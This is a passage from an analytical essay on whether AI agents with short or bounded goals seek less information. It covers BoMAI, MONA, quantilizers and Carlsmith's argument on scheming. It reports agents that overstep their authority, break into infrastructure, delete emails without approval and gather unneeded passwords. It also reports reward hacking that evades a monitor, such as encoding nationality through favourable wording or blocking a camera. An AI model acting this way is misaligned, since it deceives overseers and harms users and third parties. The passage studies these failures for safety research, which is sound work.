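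METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and vaguely hoped to find something interesting. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This looks like the convergence Bostrom predicted, but it could also be a habit. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

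Separating habit from calculation would require a comparison group, such as copies of the same model with the same tasks but different goals, and there wasn't one. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This shows that the same weights can produce very different behaviour, but the comparison changed several things at once and didn't measure how much information the model sought.

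### Agents that exceed their authority

Reports of agents going beyond their instructions have become common, but many have little to do with seeking knowledge. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent started deleting them without approval, apparently because the instruction to wait had dropped out of its working memory as it processed her large inbox, and not because it was looking for more information.

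According to SmarterArticles, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

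A survey of companies, reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026), gives a higher number that is much harder to interpret. Even if only one task in 10,000 went out of scope, a company that ran 10,500 tasks would have a 65% chance of at least one such case. The survey result may mostly reflect how much companies use agents and how closely they watch them.

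After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never did. But the latter result covers only GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Mowshowitz writes that "mission creep" is common with it, though this is one commentator's impression, not a measured rate.

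These tests compare one model with another, or count how often a model oversteps. None of them compares the same model's behavior under limited and open-ended goals, so they can't show whether limiting a goal reduces the search for information. They also tend to use hard tasks, because agents overstep on those. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that the risk is low in an ordinary back-and-forth chat and rises dramatically when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and walks away. That fits the pattern in the ExploitGym tasks, but it is a practitioner's opinion.

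The incidents that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. According to ITPro, the number of agent-related breaches under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic could run to tens of thousands, and Korman adds that a company without good monitoring may never notice what its agents do. People notice when an agent deletes an inbox or breaks into another company's servers. They are much less likely to notice when an agent reads 300 permitted files but needs only two, or when it doesn't look for a useful fact it could have found in a minute. Both behaviours would be better evidence of how much information agents seek than most break-ins are.

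## Safety designs that limit an agent's goals, and their tests

Safety researchers have designed agents with limited goals, mostly to stop them from seizing power or cheating. Such a design can rest on the hope that the agent will learn only what it needs, so that a delivery robot, for example, never finds out where customers hide their spare keys. It can also rest on the hope that the agent will have no reason to misuse what it knows, even if it learns a great deal. The robot might then know where every key is but gain nothing by entering a house.

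### A goal that ends when the door opens

An agent that maximises reward may have an incentive to take control of whatever supplies the reward, and to overcome people who try to stop it. BoMAI, the theoretical agent in a sealed box, is meant to remove this incentive. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a fuller version of the design they first published in 2019. A human operator sits with the computer in a locked room, types in observations and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode is over and it can earn no more reward from it.

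This design limits the goal but not the world model. At the start of each episode, BoMAI adopts the model that best fits its initial assumptions and its experience in all past episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn far more from this experience than a person would. If the operator supplies enough data about cancer, for example, BoMAI should learn to predict the effects of different treatments. A sufficiently advanced agent would also infer that a world exists outside the room without observing it directly.

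BoMAI's goal doesn't give it enough reason to learn all this, because much of what it learns in one episode helps only in later ones. The designers therefore added a separate rule for exploration. Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much its beliefs would change, on average, if a human mentor chose its actions throughout the episode. The mentor takes over with a probability proportional to this expected change, up to a maximum of 1. BoMAI never weighs the information against the reward it might lose by exploring.

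BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the sum of the squared exploration probabilities over all episodes has a finite expected value. A probability of $1/i$ in episode $i$ would satisfy this, and the mentor would take over about 14 times in the first million episodes. They also prove that BoMAI eventually predicts the results of both its own actions and the mentor's accurately, and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. These results assume that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers.

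### Two accurate models that disagree about reward

Accurate predictions are not enough to make BoMAI safe. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* considers two models that predict every observation equally well. In one, the reward is the number the operator types, and in the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory, BoMAI can't learn from experience which model is right. If it adopted the second, it might change the stored number by tricking the operator into starting some process after leaving the room.

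Cohen and colleagues respond by penalising models that use a lot of memory during an episode. A model that tracks how the outside world responds to BoMAI's actions during the episode needs more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. As the penalty increases, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. Those models can still use unlimited memory between episodes to work out what has happened outside.

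The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate but harmful model uses more memory than the true one. As evidence, the 2019 paper examined agents on a public leaderboard for standard learning tasks. Among those that performed better than the median, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This supports the general idea that larger systems require larger models, but it doesn't test whether a model of memory tampering would need more memory than a harmless one. The safety result also doesn't show how long BoMAI would take to reach a harmless model.

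No one could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. In an online discussion of the design, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a critic asks how useful BoMAI would be relative to the computation it requires. Its planner evaluates every possible sequence of actions, so an episode with 30 yes-or-no choices requires about a billion evaluations. The critic would bet that a billion people could do better. The reply is that a practical version would replace this exhaustive search with a more selective one.

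### Rewarding each step by its foreseeable results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a time limit to the training of actual language models. Their target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want, and no single action would have been enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with

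$$r^I+r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be later, without waiting to see what happens.

Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent may know how to carry out an undetectable hack but not do it, because it doesn't care about the reward for its later actions. MONA therefore relies on the hope that an agent won't misuse what it knows.

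The overseer's approval can also give a myopic agent reason to explore. In the earlier tunnel example, the usual route earns 0.6 a turn and the untried tunnel has a 0.2 chance of earning 1. A robot that counts only the next reward never tries the tunnel, even with 100 turns left. But an overseer who looks ahead will see that trying it has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 0.4 × 99 = 7.92 over the later turns. If the overseer adds this to the next reward as approval, the tunnel is worth 8.12 to the robot and the usual route only 0.6, so the robot tries the tunnel even though it still counts only its next reward.

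Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can do as well as possible over the whole task if the approval equals the value a perfect agent could achieve afterwards. If the approval equals what a particular expert would achieve, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. They also prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by manipulating the overseer.

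### Tests of MONA

In the first test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, had to write ten test cases for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. It earned reward for correct test cases even if they covered little of the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it was writing trivial test cases. For a problem about sorting lists, it wrote the same test case ten times, with a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both agents had the same sources of reward and differed only in whether reward for the code also counted towards writing the test cases.

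In the second test, the same model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average no more than 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent earned more, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. The MONA agent earned about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application hardly affected its decisions.

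The third test used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in one box, and the episode ends when a camera detects the box falling in. But an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two. The second box makes up for the penalty on 100 steps, twice the length of an episode, so an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box and stopped. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but it could still do so without blocking the camera.

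They also built an auction in which two agents could split the wins and keep prices low. The test was inconclusive because agents with ordinary training tried such schemes but ended up bidding against each other, as MONA agents did.

None of these tests measured how much the agents knew or how hard they tried to find things out. In the loan test, both agents started from the same pre-trained model, with the same general knowledge of Wales and England, but only one learned to use nationality in its decisions. The result supports the idea that a shorter training horizon can stop an agent from misusing knowledge, but it doesn't show whether such an agent would seek less knowledge.

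### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent can't learn a strategy that works well but makes no sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a brilliant move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a blunder. MONA would probably not have produced it. They don't recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time, because they considered the risk of undetectable reward hacking by such weak systems too small to justify giving up strategies like this.

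The overseer could learn about surprising strategies by seeing how they turn out, but this can bring the hacking back. In one version of the loan test, the approval depended on how a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The agent learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the copy responded to it. To keep MONA safe, the designers must therefore ignore some of the best evidence about what works, which also limits what the agent can learn from training.

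The method doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. A shorter horizon also doesn't always make an agent earn less reward. Farquhar and colleagues describe a simple problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the immediate reward happens to lead the first down the better path. An agent could set up a hack by the same kind of accident and exploit it later.

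Heath (2026) re-examined the test with the boxes and the camera in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the data that the original researchers released, the hacking rate was 91.5% for a neural network with ordinary training and 0% for one trained with MONA. The MONA network did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath didn't retrain these networks, so this part of the paper confirms what the original data contain but doesn't show that a new experiment would give the same result.

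Heath also tried a more realistic overseer, made of two simple programs that learned from examples. One estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, the other estimated how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the difference between their estimates became the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. The agent may have avoided hacking only because it had learned so little.

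### Good enough instead of best

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any plan with an expected result above some threshold, instead of looking for the best plan. In the earlier example, where successive surveys raise a robot's chance of delivering a parcel from 0.60 to 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999, a robot with a threshold of 0.95 has to do two surveys. The third is optional, because the plans with and without it are both acceptable. A satisficer therefore doesn't have to keep checking forever, as Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips does, but its goal doesn't stop it from doing so.

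Stuart Armstrong raises a more serious version of this problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer may find it easy to reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser or building one. If a robot needs a 0.95 chance of success, its goal doesn't rule out building a machine that aims for a 0.9999 chance and gathers all the information that might help. The designers could require the satisficer to choose the acceptable plan that takes the least effort, but they would have to count the effort of everything it builds.

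Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) restricts the agent to a range of ordinary actions. The designers might start with all the ways human couriers deliver parcels, weighted by how common each is. The agent ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. If $q$ is 0.1, the agent can be at most ten times as likely as a courier to take any particular action, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. This limit holds for any ranking, so it holds even if the agent has a terrible world model. The guarantee weakens if the agent makes a new random choice at every step. After three steps, a harmful sequence could be 1,000 times as likely as among the couriers.

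A quantilizer can prevent unusual learning as well as unusual harm. Suppose a robot picks at random from the best tenth of couriers' plans. If 5% of couriers study a map before they set off, and theirs are the best plans, the robot will study a map half the time. If no courier has ever surveyed the whole town, the robot never will, however useful a survey would be. But if couriers routinely read everything they can about their customers, the robot may do so too. Farquhar and colleagues point out that choosing the fraction and the starting distribution is difficult.

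### Services, and knowledge without goals

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes getting the benefits of advanced AI from many services that each do a bounded task, instead of from one agent with long-term goals. Developing better services can be one of these tasks. For example, one service could make the maps that all the delivery services use. Each service would need only the knowledge its own task required, but the system as a whole could learn as much as a single ambitious agent.

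In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) go further and propose a "Scientist AI" that would build an accurate model of the world and use it to answer questions, but would have no goals of its own. Limiting what it learns would defeat the purpose of the design, which depends on separating knowledge from any wish to use it. But some causal knowledge requires experiments, such as pushing down a barometer's needle to see whether rain follows, and people would have to perform these for the Scientist AI. If it chose the experiments itself, its designers would have to keep this from becoming a goal of gaining information.

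Training a system to predict may not give it longer-term goals. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, an online essay, argues that such training scores every output immediately, so the system never has to do something now to earn a reward later, unlike an agent whose only reward comes at the end of a long game. According to the essay, this argument needs testing, and immediate scores don't fully determine what a system will do in situations unlike its training.

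A commenter replies that a system with no goals of its own could still imitate people who have them. If it can imitate a conversation, it might imitate a committee of ten clever people who plan a thousand times faster than real ones. The author agrees that a predictor without goals could still be dangerous.

### Where safety requires ignorance

Most of these designs don't need the agent to be ignorant, and an ignorant BoMAI could be dangerous. But BoMAI and MONA agents still have a reason to learn about the person who judges them. BoMAI earns reward for a convincing answer whether or not it is correct, and a MONA agent earns approval for an action that only looks useful. A shorter goal horizon doesn't remove this reason, because the agent benefits as soon as it fools the judge. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were also looking mostly for information about how a test would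 score them.

For this kind of knowledge, the designers must either hope that the agent won't learn too much or find a judge who is hard to fool. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that operators could become harder to fool with practice. After BoMAI proposes a solution, they could ask it in the next episode for the best argument that the solution will fail. The paper treats deception inside the box as a problem people could fix by trial and error, since BoMAI would gain nothing from causing harm outside it.

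The first hope also matters for privacy, because collecting the information may itself be the harm. The coding assistant that collected unneeded passwords exposed them whether or not it used them, and its limited task didn't prevent this. Designers would have to restrict what such an agent can open or penalise it for reading more than it needs.

### When the limit doesn't hold

Training that rewards only immediate results can still produce an agent that acts for later ones. David Krueger and colleagues examine this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). It can happen when a second process selects among the agents over a longer period. Suppose a company trains 100 robots and rewards each one only for the current day's deliveries. A robot that spends an hour studying the map makes one fewer delivery that day and two more the next, so the training discourages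 studying. But over a week, a robot that studies every day loses seven deliveries and gains twelve. If engineers copy the robots with the highest weekly totals, they will favour those that study, even though nobody intended to reward planning ahead.

A company that trains its models on short tasks but keeps the versions that do best on long ones could undo its own time limit. The proof about MONA's incentives doesn't rule this out, because it covers what the training objective rewards, not the finished agent's goals. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers give a model a lasting character, it might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

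Instructions can fail too. In the BioBlue benchmark (2025), language models have to keep a quantity within bounds, but they may drift into maximising it. If a robot with a quota of twenty parcels starts trying to deliver as many as it can, a map that would double its capacity becomes useful again. Its reason to learn then depends on the goal it is acting on, not the one it was given. This drift doesn't prove that a model has acquired an open-ended goal, since the model might only be repeating a pattern in its earlier actions. In either case, a designer couldn't rely on the quota to limit the robot's learning.

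### Short-term goals and long tasks

Even a limit that works will make little difference if people need agents without it. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects strong pressure to build AI systems with long-term goals, because people want long-term results, such as making a company as profitable as possible in a year. Developers also want a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. But he argues that AI systems with only short-term goals could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as finding bugs, running short experiments and writing papers under supervision.

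Carlsmith thinks such systems could help with some long-term projects that people can't manage alone. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. You ask an AI what to do next, and it cares only about the reward you give it for its answer. If you can recognise a good next step when you see one, its best strategy is to suggest steps that will make you a billion dollars. You can ask again whenever circumstances change. Carlsmith argues that if the AI can fool you, you will get plans that look good but don't work, not plans that help it take over.

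To give good answers, this AI would need to know a lot about markets, laws and people, and be able to predict them more than a year ahead, even though its goal horizon would be a few minutes. An AI that learned only about the next few minutes would be useless for the project, so Carlsmith's proposal also relies on the hope that an agent can know a lot without misusing what it knows.

He accepts several reasons for doubt. Some essential tasks may be too hard for people even to check, and developers may not be able to control which goals an AI ends up with. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. Systems with long-term goals may also work better, so competitors may build them anyway.

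Another argument is that being able to do long tasks is nearly the same thing as behaving in a goal-directed way. To finish a large project despite unexpected obstacles, an AI has to notice and understand each one, find a way past it and return to its original target. An AI that does this reliably behaves as if it wants to reach the target, whatever is going on inside it. That target may also differ from the one its developers chose. For example, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up with desires for things like food and company, and later invented birth control.

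If this argument is right, an agent that can do long tasks will tend to learn about whatever obstructs it, because understanding obstacles is part of being able to do such tasks. Carlsmith's example avoids some of the problem because the user keeps the task going by coming back for each new step, whereas an AI working alone for a week would have to keep itself going.

But the argument doesn't show that the agent's goal must last longer than its task. A chess program keeps playing for checkmate whatever its opponent does, and nothing that happens after the game affects its choice of move. An agent with a week-long project could be just as persistent until the deadline and still have no reason to learn anything that would be useful only afterwards. Carlsmith's proposal is most vulnerable on a separate question, which is whether developers could reliably give the agent a goal that ends at the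 deadline.
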